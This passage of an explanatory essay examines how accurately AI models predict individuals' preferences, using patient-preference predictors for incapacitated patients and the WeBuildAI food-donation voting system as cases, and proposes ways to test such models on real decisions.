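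*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* replies that human surrogates have the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer them. In a simplified calculation, the problem narrows the model's lead over relatives but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the model predicts healthy people's answers with 80% accuracy and relatives with 68%. If illness then reverses 30% of the answers, regardless of who predicted them correctly, the model is right about the later preference 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and relatives 57%. The model's lead falls from 12 points to about five.

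The independence assumption favours the model. A daughter who has sat with her father through months of treatment may have noticed that his wishes have changed since he was healthy, but the old posts used to train a model would not reflect that change. In that case, relatives could predict a patient's wishes in real treatment decisions better than the model, despite doing worse in the test.

Researchers could also ask patients who regain decision-making capacity what they would have wanted. However, these patients know how their treatment turned out, which may influence their answers, and they are unlikely to be typical of those who never recover. Substituted judgment also depends on the patient having a definite preference, which may not exist if the patient never formed a view about life on a ventilator and would have decided differently depending on how a doctor described it. A predictor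 could still estimate what similar people choose, but personalisation was supposed to replace that population-based method.

### Models that vote on food donations

In WeBuildAI, a project they described in 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues could still consult the people who supplied the answers. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff, and each compared pairs of possible recipients.

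*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reports that the researchers fitted models for 18 participants using eight features, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood, the organisation's size and the weeks since its last donation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an early account of the project, says that many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons and that the models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. This is about the same as for kidney choices, and neither figure comes with a population baseline.

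As *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains, each participant's model ranks the organisations, and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings to choose a recipient. With 300 organisations, a model's first choice would get 299 points, its second 298, and so on down to zero. The organisation with the most points in total comes first.

Accuracy on pairs can overstate how well a model picks a person's favourite. Two organisations drawn at random usually differ a lot, so most comparisons are easy. The best few out of several hundred may be almost tied, and a model is most likely to get those comparisons wrong. The vote also hides individual errors, because one bad model among 18 will seldom change the winner. The service could therefore allocate food sensibly while misrepresenting one of its volunteers every time.

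Whether participants approve of their models, or prefer them to rules they wrote themselves, matters when deciding whether a model may vote on their behalf, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people preferred some summaries of their taste in films over others that predicted their choices at least as well. Similarly, a participant might trust their own written rules because the rules are easy to understand, or trust a learned model because it agrees with them on a few memorable cases.

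A food-donation service could test a model's accuracy on real decisions in a way that a hospital often can't. When a donation arrives, a researcher could ask a participant where it should go before showing them the model's choice, and then send the donation where the participant chose. Repeating this with each participant over a few dozen donations would measure each model's held-out accuracy on decisions with real consequences. Eighteen participants would be too few to say much about people in general, but enough to find out whether these particular models predict their participants' decisions well enough to vote on their behalf.
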